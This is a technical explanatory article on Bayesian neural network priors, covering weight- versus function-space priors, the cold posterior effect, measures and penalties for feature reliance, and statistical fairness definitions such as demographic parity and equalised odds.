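# Feature-importance and fairness constraints in the priors of Bayesian neural networks

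## Bayesian neural networks and the choice of a prior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits a set of labelled examples. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, so its predictions can reflect how uncertain the weights remain given the examples. David MacKay and Radford Neal did much of the foundational work in the early 1990s.

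The prior of a Bayesian neural network (BNN) is the distribution over its weights before training on any labels. In principle, this is where people put what they already know. The knowledge that matters here is that a network should not rely on some feature of its input, or that it should treat certain groups or individuals alike. Both requirements are easy to state in words but hard to turn into a distribution over weights because of how BNNs work.

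### From prior to prediction

Write w for the weights and D for the labelled data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior p(w) to obtain the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, known as the evidence, is the integral of the numerator over all possible weights. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

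p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, a program draws weight settings from the posterior, runs the network with each, and averages the outputs. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses 100 draws.

To see what the averaging achieves, suppose an animal classifier has only three possible weight settings and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. Setting A responds to the animal's shape, setting B to the grass, and setting C weakly to both.

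| Setting | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | "Cow", for a cow on grass | "Cow", for a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shape) | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B (grass) | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C (both, weakly) | 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Posterior predictive | | | | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The photographs cannot separate A from B. On a familiar scene the two agree, and the average prediction is a confident 0.90. On the beach they disagree, and the average drops to 0.50, which fairly reflects what the data support. Someone who knows that grass does not make a cow might instead choose a prior of 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C. With the same photographs, the posterior then becomes roughly 0.71, 0.12 and 0.18, and the prediction for the beach rises to 0.76. An informative prior is useful because it brings existing knowledge to predictions that the data leave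 uncertain.

### Sampling, variational inference and the single best setting

The sums can be done by hand for three settings, but with millions of weights the evidence integral has no closed form, so every practical BNN uses an approximation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) surveys the options, a few of which recur throughout this subject.

Sampling methods produce a collection of weight settings that behave like draws from the posterior. Define the energy U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), which is low where the posterior is high. Langevin dynamics, in its simplest form, repeats the step

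w ← w − h ∇U(w) + √(2h) ξ

where h is a small step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the noise this is plain gradient descent, which slides into a minimum and stays there. The noise keeps the weights moving, and for small steps the share of time they spend in a region approaches the posterior probability of that region. The stochastic-gradient version (SGLD) estimates ∇U from a small batch of examples, which makes it affordable and slightly wrong. More exact sampling is possible at a price. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate relative of Langevin sampling, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They meant it as a measuring instrument and never proposed it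 for everyday use.

Particle methods move a fixed group of M networks at once. In Stein variational gradient descent, which Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang introduced in 2016, each network i takes the step

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (1/M) Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇ log p(wⱼ | D) + ∇ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ]

Here η is a step size, k is a function that is large when its two arguments are close, and both gradients are with respect to wⱼ. The first term pulls the group towards weights of high posterior probability, and the second pushes its members apart so that they don't all end up in the same place.

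Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight (the "mean-field" choice), and searches the family for the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ posterior), a non-negative number that is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The posterior is unknown, but a line of algebra gives KL(q ‖ posterior) = log p(D) − ELBO(q), with

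ELBO(q) = E[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where the expectation is over weights drawn from q. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising this "evidence lower bound" brings q closer to the posterior. Its first term rewards fit to the data, and its second penalises departure from the prior.

The option that takes the least computation is to look for the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w). With a Gaussian prior, the second term is a penalty on the sum of squared weights, so ordinary training with "weight decay" is MAP estimation. But MAP estimation discards the uncertainty about the weights. In the toy case with equal priors, A and B tie, and MAP would return only one of them. Its prediction for the cow on the beach would be a confident 0.95 or 0.05, with no sign that the other answer had equal support.

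In all of these methods the prior appears in a single term, either log p(w) or the KL divergence, so one can add knowledge by changing only that term. The log-likelihood has one term per training example, so the prior's relative influence shrinks as the data grow.

### What the usual prior leaves out

Nearly everyone starts with the isotropic Gaussian prior, an independent Gaussian with mean zero on every weight. The *probly* benchmark sets its standard deviation to 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For the much larger ImageNet, it centres the prior on the weights of an already trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* that the zero-mean default makes the computation tractable but captures no knowledge about the task.

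An expert cannot simply adjust the prior on the weights, because individual weights don't represent anything an expert would have a view on. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) analyse a very small network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, so that f(x) = w₁w₂x. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all give the function 6x, so someone who knows a great deal about the slope still knows nothing about w₁. Yet a Gaussian prior with variance 1 gives (2, 3) a density about 160,000 times that of (1, 6), because the density depends on the sum of squares, which is 13 for the first and 37 for the second.

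Adding more hidden units increases the redundancy. Swapping units, flipping signs in pairs or, in this linear case, rotating the whole weight vector leaves the function unchanged. Kobialka and colleagues show that as the number of units M grows, with the slope β held fixed, each single weight keeps mean zero and nearly its prior variance, while the covariance between the two weights of a unit shrinks to β/M. The data therefore barely change the distribution of any single weight. In larger networks, with up to 10 million posterior samples, they found the same prior-like distributions for many individual weights, especially in the middle layers, together with an intricate pattern of correlations between them that contains what the network has learned.

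Redundancy also makes the approximations less accurate. A single Gaussian fitted to cover both (2, 3) and (−2, −3) is centred at (0, 0), where the slope is zero and the fit is terrible. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) documents the general problem for swaps of hidden units, where an approximation with one peak can settle between equivalent peaks and predict worse as a result.

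Kobialka and colleagues recommend the usual isotropic Gaussian prior because it is unchanged by sign flips, swaps and rotations, and so does not favour one labelling of the hidden units over another. That is a good argument for a neutral default, but it offers little to someone with knowledge to put in, and the prior is neutral only about the weights, not about the network's predictions. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew 20-layer image classifiers at random from a standard Gaussian prior and ran them on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw put most of its probability on the same few classes whatever the picture, which nobody would choose as a prior belief about photographs. This is easy to miss because the classes come out about equally likely when averaged over many draws.

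### Weight space and function space

A prior on a network's weights is hard to choose because people's knowledge is nearly always about the functions the network can compute. Weight space is the set of possible weight settings, and function space is the set of input–output functions those settings produce. Every prior on weights, together with an architecture, induces a prior on functions.

A Gaussian process is a prior directly on functions. It treats the outputs at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, and so determines which inputs should have similar outputs. With the common choice k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), outputs have correlation 0.61 when their inputs are at distance 1, and 0.01 at distance 3. The functions are therefore smooth, and the user can rescale the distance to set how quickly they vary. A periodic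 kernel makes the outputs repeat. An engineer who knows that a signal is smooth or seasonal can express this with a one-line formula for the kernel.

The two kinds of prior meet in a result of Neal's from the 1990s: as a one-layer network with independent Gaussian weights becomes infinitely wide, its prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process. Later work extended this to deep networks. But the network's activation function determines the limiting kernel, so the user does not get to choose it freely, and Gaussian processes themselves become expensive on large datasets, with a cost that in the basic setting grows as the cube of the number of data points. Several recent methods try to get the best of both. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, start from a kernel the user has chosen and build a weight prior

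p(w) ∝ exp(−½ ⟨f_w, S⁻¹ f_w⟩)

where f_w is the function the network computes, S is the operator that the kernel defines, and the angle brackets denote an integral over the inputs. The density of a weight setting then depends only on its function, so (2, 3) and (1, 6) come out equal. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for approximate inference, takes a related route and offers Gaussian process priors in function space on the ground that a good prior on the weights themselves is "virtually impossible" to formulate.

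Some people want a prior to express requirements other than smoothness and periodicity. The maker of an image classifier may want it to ignore the background, as in the case of the cow. Sam and colleagues express this as a small input gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as one input feature changes, for every background pixel. An employer may want a hiring model that does not disadvantage a group of applicants, which on one reading means that the model should recommend people from each group at similar rates. Both requests concern the function the network computes, and neither specifies any weights. The second also depends on who applies, since that affects the rates. Sam and colleagues ask how one would write fairness into a kernel at all, and they instead learn a weight prior from a numerical measure of how badly a network violates the request.

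### How much the weight prior matters in practice

All this effort would be wasted if the prior made no difference to a trained BNN, and there is evidence that bears on this. Much of it concerns the cold posterior effect, which Wenzel and colleagues named and documented in 2020. They raised the posterior to a power,

[p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

with a "temperature" T. At T = 1 this is the correct Bayesian answer. Below 1 the distribution becomes artificially sharp, as if each example had occurred 1/T times, and at T = 0 only the MAP estimate remains. If the model is right and the computation exact, T = 1 should predict best on average. For their image classifier, temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved accuracy, and even T = 0.0001 beat T = 1. For a classifier of film reviews the best range was about 0.01 to 0.2. The authors suspected the Gaussian prior, but changing its variance did not remove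 the effect.

Izmailov and colleagues then found little evidence of it with their far more accurate sampler. They attributed the earlier result largely to data augmentation, which adds flipped and cropped copies of the training images. On the film reviews, Gaussian, mixture-of-Gaussians and logistic priors gave accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. They concluded that architecture matters more than the weight prior in determining which functions a BNN favours.

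*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the benefit of cold posteriors to errors in approximate inference. It studies linear regression with a prior that is correct by construction, where the exact posterior is available for comparison. Mean-field inference gave predictions that were too uncertain, on average, for inputs like the training data. In an extreme case with 1,024 dimensions, the predictions were almost the same as those made without any data. Cooling the posterior brought them back to the exact answer. A cold posterior can therefore help even when the prior is correct, although the proof covers only linear models and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

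The most direct test of prior choice is by Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They crossed four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with several inference methods and with temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, on three image datasets without augmentation. The curves for the four priors largely overlapped. The inference method mattered far more. Mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and the weakest accuracy, while particle methods were steadier and often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues also note that Fortuin and colleagues found benefits from heavy-tailed priors in 2022 using computationally intensive sampling, so less intensive inference may be hiding real differences between priors.

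The four families differ mainly in how often they allow a very large individual weight, and this difference encodes nothing about backgrounds or applicants. The result therefore does not prove that priors have no effect. Cheng and colleagues make the same point, and they list function-space priors and the learned priors of Sam and colleagues among the things they did not test.

Tempering can weaken a requirement built into a prior. The form of cooling described above sharpens the prior and likelihood together, which preserves the balance between them. Variational methods more often temper only the likelihood, which amounts to shrinking the KL term. Wenzel and colleagues found published papers that had multiplied this term by factors from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵. At the lower end of that range, the prior and any requirement in it have almost no influence relative to the data.

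## What it means for a network to rely on a feature

Writing "do not rely on this feature" into a prior requires a measure of reliance. Under the strictest definition, an input is irrelevant if changing it never changes the function's output, whatever the values of the other inputs. Cai (2026) adopts this definition for a survey of feature selection in *Sparsity by Default*. Nobody can check this condition at every point of a large network's input space, so people use simpler measures, which can give very different answers for the same network.

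### Four measures of importance

The oldest measure of reliance is the size of the weights on the connections leaving the input. Another is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, at a single example. One can also change the feature, keep the others fixed, and record the largest change in the output.

Attribution scores divide the network's output for one example among the features. The best known are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their values from the example and the rest take random values from a reference collection of inputs, the "baseline". The Shapley value of feature j is the average of v(S with j added) − v(S) over all orders of adding the features, where S is the set of features added before j.

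Consider a network with three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one hidden unit for each input:

f(x) = σ(10x₁) + 0.002 · (50x₂) + 0.5x₃

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which levels off near 0 and 1. The network classifies an input as "yes" when f exceeds 0.5. For the example x = (1, 1, 0), f is 1.1, so the classification is "yes". The four measures have the following values when the baseline is spread evenly over each input's range.

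| Measure at x = (1, 1, 0) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight leaving the input | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Input gradient | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Largest change in output when the feature is altered | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each row ranks the inputs differently. Only x₁ can change the answer on its own. Moving it to −1 lowers the output to 0.1, while the worst settings of x₂ and x₃ leave it at 0.9 and 0.6. The gradient for x₁ is still almost zero, because the sigmoid is so close to its upper limit that a small change in x₁ barely changes the output. The large weight on x₂ has little effect because a later weight of 0.002 shrinks its contribution. x₃ has a Shapley value of zero only because its value in this example is the average of its range.

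The gradient and the altered-feature measure are closely related. *Controlled Direct Effect Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2019 workshop paper by Du, Ross and colleagues, starts from a causal notion of importance, the change in an outcome when one thing changes and everything else stays fixed. This is hard to estimate in the world but easy to compute for a network, because one can run the network again with one input changed. For a very small step, the change in the output is the step times the gradient. The two measures differ when the step is large, as it is for x₁.

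### Priors on the weights leaving an input

Weight-level importance gave rise to the oldest BNN priors for feature relevance. In automatic relevance determination (ARD), which MacKay devised in the early 1990s, all the weights wᵢⱼ leaving input i share a prior scale λᵢ:

wᵢⱼ ~ N(0, σ²λᵢ²)

where σ is now a scale common to the whole layer. The user does not choose λᵢ. MacKay set these scales by maximising the evidence p(D), and Neal sampled them along with the weights.

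A model with a single weight (and σ = 1) shows why this turns off useless inputs. Suppose the data alone would put the weight at ŵ, with standard error s. Averaged over the prior, ŵ has a Gaussian distribution with variance λ² + s², so

log p(D) = −½ log(λ² + s²) − ŵ² / (2(λ² + s²)) + constant

The first term falls as λ grows, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many datasets that did not occur. The second term rises, because a wide prior makes a large ŵ less surprising. The best value is λ² = ŵ² − s², or zero if this difference is negative. With s = 0.2, an input with ŵ = 1 gets a scale of λ = 0.98, and one with ŵ = 0.1 gets a scale of zero.

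Cai recounts that MacKay used ARD to win a 1993 energy-forecasting contest by a wide margin, in a field of roughly 150 entrants. Researchers later applied ARD to Gaussian processes, where each input has a lengthscale, the distance over which the function varies noticeably. Cai fits 120 observations in which only one of two inputs matters. The relevant input gets a lengthscale of about 1.7 and the irrelevant one about 140, so the fitted function is nearly flat along the irrelevant input. Cai stresses that this sparsity is effective rather than exact, since the irrelevant input still has a slight influence.

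A more basic limitation for someone who wants to forbid a feature is that ARD learns relevance from the training data. In the previous section's cow photographs, grass predicts the label well, so nothing would lead ARD to turn it off.

Sparsity priors add the belief that most inputs do not matter. The horseshoe prior, which Carvalho, Polson and Scott proposed in 2009, draws each scale from a half-Cauchy distribution, with density proportional to 1/(1 + λ²) for positive λ. Half of the draws fall below 1, but about 6% exceed 10. The resulting prior on a weight has a tall spike at zero and thick tails, so it pulls most weights close to zero but barely shrinks a few large ones.

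Whether the prior selects hidden units or inputs depends on which weights share a scale. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors*, gave each hidden unit its own scale, which prunes units, and *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) does the same. Feature selection requires a scale for each input, as in *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care* (2019). That paper also explains that just keeping an input's first-layer weights small would not be enough, because large weights in deeper layers could restore the input's influence.

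The horseshoe gives an expert no simple way to state how many inputs matter. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, addressed this with a variant of the "spike-and-slab" prior. The standard version switches each input off independently with probability 1 − p, so with D inputs the number left on follows a binomial distribution around pD. Cui and colleagues let the expert choose any distribution p(m) for the number m of relevant inputs, for instance "anything from 0 to 30 is equally likely". All sets of m inputs are then equally probable, which gives any particular set the probability

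p(m) / C(D, m)

where C(D, m) is the number of ways to choose m inputs out of D. The inputs now compete for places, so finding a true one makes it easier to reject a false one.

Cui and colleagues also encode in the prior how much of the outcome the inputs can explain. In genetics, a single gene may account for as little as 1% of the variation in a trait, but networks drawn from most default priors explain far more. They tune the prior's remaining scales until its networks explain roughly the right share.

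This knowledge helped most where data were poor. On seven public datasets with 100 irrelevant inputs and heavy noise added, the prior with both kinds of knowledge was the most accurate on five. On the smallest dataset, which covers yacht hydrodynamics, it explained 18.6% of the variance in new data, compared with 11.2% for the same model without the knowledge. The sparsity part brought no clear improvement on the original datasets, as expected when there are no irrelevant inputs to remove. For one of six genes in a study of 4,620 people, only the fully informed prior predicted better than simply using the average.

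These priors can encode the belief that few inputs matter. Giving one input a small fixed scale can also encode the belief that this particular input probably matters little. Cui and colleagues assume no knowledge of which inputs are relevant, but note that this assumption would be easy to relax. Setting every weight leaving an input to zero satisfies even the strict definition of irrelevance.

Giving a feature zero importance may not achieve what the user wanted. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each take the values −1 and 1 equally often and agree in 95% of cases, and the network computes f = x₂. Then x₁ has zero importance by every measure in the table above. Yet the average output is 0.9 for cases with x₁ = 1 and −0.9 for cases with x₁ = −1, because x₂ contains nearly the same information as x₁.

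When a simple network takes images as input, no choice of prior scale for a first-layer weight corresponds to ignoring the background, because each of these weights belongs to a fixed pixel. The pixel in the lower left corner may show grass in one photograph and a hoof in the next.

### Penalising the input gradient

A gradient, unlike a weight, can be different for every example. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used this to train networks with a mask for each example. The mask entry Aₙd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. They minimised

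−Σₙ log ŷₙ(correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n. The first term asks for right answers, the second for small gradients wherever the mask is 1, and the third is ordinary weight decay. They chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features and not to enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

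The network in this work is not Bayesian, but minimising the sum is MAP estimation with a prior. This prior is a Gaussian multiplied by a factor that makes networks with large forbidden gradients less probable.

Their best-known test is DecoyMNIST, a modified version of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Each image has a 4 × 4 grey patch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the patch has brightness 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so its shade identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. A network can therefore do very well in training by reading the patch, and its performance on the test images shows whether it did.

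Their small network reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% and only 55% on DecoyMNIST. The gradient penalty on the patch brought test accuracy back to the level of ordinary MNIST. Sam and colleagues later used the same benchmark for their learned BNN prior.

In a second test, Ross and colleagues joined data about iris flowers to data about breast tumours, making a table of 34 measurements. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. When they trained the network with a penalty on those measurements, removing them left accuracy almost unchanged.

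λ₁ is hard to choose because a validation set drawn from the same source has the same misleading patch, so a network that relies on the patch still scores well in validation. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. In their experiments, a value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger one left the network no better than guessing.

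DecoyMNIST is also easier than it looks. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so a fixed prior on pixels could exclude all four corners and lose almost nothing. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) built a harder version in which a coloured panel fills half the image and the digit the other half, with the sides swapped at random. Every pixel is sometimes part of the digit, so separating the digit from the panel requires a mask for each example.

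### How a flat gradient can hide reliance

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the boundary between two answers. The table above gives an example. Suppose a network assigns "yes" the probability σ(10x₁), and the data contain only x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. The gradient of that probability is about 0.0005 at every data point, although the probability rises from almost 0 at x₁ = −1 to almost 1 at x₁ = 1.

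Ross and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it uses log-probabilities. The derivative of log σ(10x₁) + log σ(−10x₁) is 10(1 − 2σ(10x₁)), which is about −10 at x₁ = 1, because the log-probability of the less likely answer keeps falling at a steady rate even after its probability has levelled off. They report that this version worked best in practice.

Taking logarithms does not help when the score inside the sigmoid is flat at the data points but varies between them. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional points with a gradient penalty on the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes ran almost vertically at the training points, as intended, but curved between them, so the vertical coordinate still affected the prediction. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

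Even if a Gaussian process is constrained to have zero slope in x₂ at every training point, moving x₂ by δ still changes the function by at least an amount proportional to δ · E[1/ℓ²], where ℓ is the lengthscale. This lower bound is small only if the prior already favours very smooth functions. Favouring smoothness is only a partial fix, and it reduces accuracy when the true relationship is not smooth. In the Bayesian setting, how well a gradient penalty works therefore depends on the rest of the prior.

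Another weakness of penalising the absolute size of the gradient is that a network can satisfy the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues found signs of this in their version of DecoyMNIST. After training with a gradient penalty, the typical gradient over the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient over the digit. Du and colleagues had earlier encountered a similar problem and penalised the angle between two gradients instead of their product. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) instead penalises the share of the total gradient that falls on a graph's irrelevant nodes.

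### Training on altered inputs

If the aim is that altering a feature should not alter the answer, one can train for that directly. Heo and colleagues add to the ordinary loss on each example a second term,

α · max_ε loss( f(x + ε·m), y )

where m is the mask of irrelevant features, ε is a perturbation no larger than κ in any feature, and α sets the weight of the term. The network has to give the right answer under the most damaging change to the masked region. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so they try random noise, a gradient-guided search for the worst case, and a method that computes guaranteed bounds on the output.

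They tested these on their version of DecoyMNIST, on leaf photographs with a misleading background, and on pictures of skin lesions. Half of the harmless cases in the lesion data contain a coloured patch. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, on the group of images it handled worst. The gradient-guided search represents the perturbation methods.

| Training method | DecoyMNIST, harder version | Leaves | Skin lesions |
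|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Perturbations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Perturbations beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets by this measure, though the penalty had the better average accuracy on DecoyMNIST (72.5% against 67.6%). Combining the two produced the large gain on that dataset. A small calculation by Heo and colleagues suggests why perturbations alone work poorly when the forbidden region is large. In their example, D irrelevant features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. A linear model trained with random perturbations puts a weight of only K/(K + D) on the relevant feature, which is a quarter when K = 100 and D = 300.

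In 2017, Ross and colleagues considered perturbations but preferred gradients, because perturbing a feature requires someone to decide what the altered feature should look like. That objection still holds for data such as medical records, where many combinations of values never occur. But gradients also have problems with unfamiliar inputs. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that imperceptible changes to an input can greatly alter its gradient, so penalizing the gradient at a single point may not reliably suppress a shortcut.

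### What attribution scores can reveal

The gradient depends only on how the network behaves very near the example, while a score such as the Shapley value also takes account of inputs far from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that penalising such a score can be worse than penalising the gradient. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. It is linear if, for a function that is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's score depends only on its own term. Shapley values in their usual software form (SHAP) and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the example, have both properties.

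Suppose a user looks at such a score and has to decide whether the output is flat or varies as one feature changes near the example. Call the chance of recognising a flat function the specificity and the chance of detecting a varying one the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable network. For any rule based on the score alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and tossing a coin achieves equality. The proof rests on a construction. For any behaviour near the example and any score whatever, there is a network that has both, because one can adjust the function elsewhere until the score comes out as desired. The networks need only be flexible enough to represent simple piecewise linear functions.

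This is a worst-case theorem, so feature-importance methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in nearly all cases. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than chance on images. According to the theory, plain gradients have one advantage, which is that they reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

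The construction also shows that a network can rely on a feature without an explanation method revealing it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an optimiser with a penalty on explanations will make whatever change lowers the penalty with the least loss of accuracy. That change may alter only the explanation and leave the reliance in place. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how much this happens in practice in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image.

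Gradient penalties raised the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with the shortcut scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing masked out raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Masking had less effect on the colour cast, which also covers the clothing, and the gradient penalties were more competitive there.

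These gains are far smaller than the one Ross and colleagues reported on DecoyMNIST, partly because the averages include weak shortcuts, where there was little to correct. Even so, the results are good evidence that a network's explanations can look better while its accuracy barely changes.

The natural reply is to check a network with something other than the measure it was trained on. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it many times on altered inputs. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, then n random trials within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with probability

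1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials on one feature already give 92%. For ten pixels at once, the cost rises to roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%, and it grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The guarantee also needs a known value of L.

### Prescribing the average response

A further measure of importance avoids the focus on single examples. The partial dependence of a function on feature k is its average output when that feature takes a chosen value and the others keep the values they have in the data:

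PD(xₖ) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xₖ, the other features of example i)

In *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) train networks to match a curve that an expert prescribes. Their loss is (1 − λ) times the ordinary squared error plus λ times the squared distance between the network's partial dependence and the curve. The expert needs to know only the curve's shape. For the strength of concrete, they used a · ln(age) + b and let the program learn a and b. A flat curve would mean that a feature should have no average effect, but their experiments use curves that are not flat.

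One can enforce the curve at evenly spaced values of the feature, including values that never occur in the data. When the training data contained only concrete up to 15 days old, networks constrained at evenly spaced ages predicted the strength of older concrete nearly as well as if they had seen such samples. Networks constrained only at the observed ages did little better than unconstrained ones, and did worse when there were very few samples. Gradient penalties have the same weakness between data points, but here spacing the constraints evenly is a simple fix. Claes and colleagues train a single network, so their method does not yet provide a distribution over weights.

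Averaging can also hide a feature's effect. Let f = x₁x₂, with x₂ equal to −1 or 1 equally often. The partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, even though increasing x₁ raises the prediction in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half. Claes and colleagues recognize that opposite effects can cancel, and suggest constraining a separate curve for each example.

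## Fairness requirements as constraints on a network

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) argues that making a model ignore people's group is an ineffective way to make it fair, because other features often reveal the group. If an employer used the methods of the previous section to make a hiring model ignore each applicant's group, the model might still infer it from features such as the languages an applicant speaks at home.

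Most definitions of fairness therefore concern a model's predictions, not its inputs. In the formulas below, A is a person's group (0 or 1), Y is the true label (0 or 1), and Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y.

### Comparing groups

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The difference between the two sides is the parity gap. When a network outputs a score, Ŷ is usually 1 if the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025). Two groups can have the same average score without parity. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.4, while half of group 1 scores 0.2 and half scores 0.6, both averages are 0.4, but at a threshold of 0.5 the positive rates are 0% and 50%. For models that output a number, such as a salary, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*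 (2025) defines strict parity as the same distribution of outputs in every group.

Demographic parity does not constrain which members of a group receive positive predictions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to pick the strongest ones. Parity can also rule out a perfectly accurate model. If 50% of one group and 20% of another repay their loans, a bank that predicts every outcome correctly violates parity.

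Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal true-positive rates (y = 1) and equal false-positive rates (y = 0). A model that predicts every label correctly always meets both conditions. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for y = 1. The number of conditions grows with the number of classes. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) counts 20 conditions for demographic parity and 200 for equalised odds when there are two groups and ten classes.

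Equalised odds compares error rates measured against the recorded labels, which is a problem when those labels are biased. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so the label partly reflects where the police were. Equalising error rates relative to that label does not remove the bias.

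Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group g:

min over g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

Here G usually combines an attribute with the true label, as in "waterbird on land". In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where waterbirds mostly appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. Training accuracy was close to 100% in every group, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

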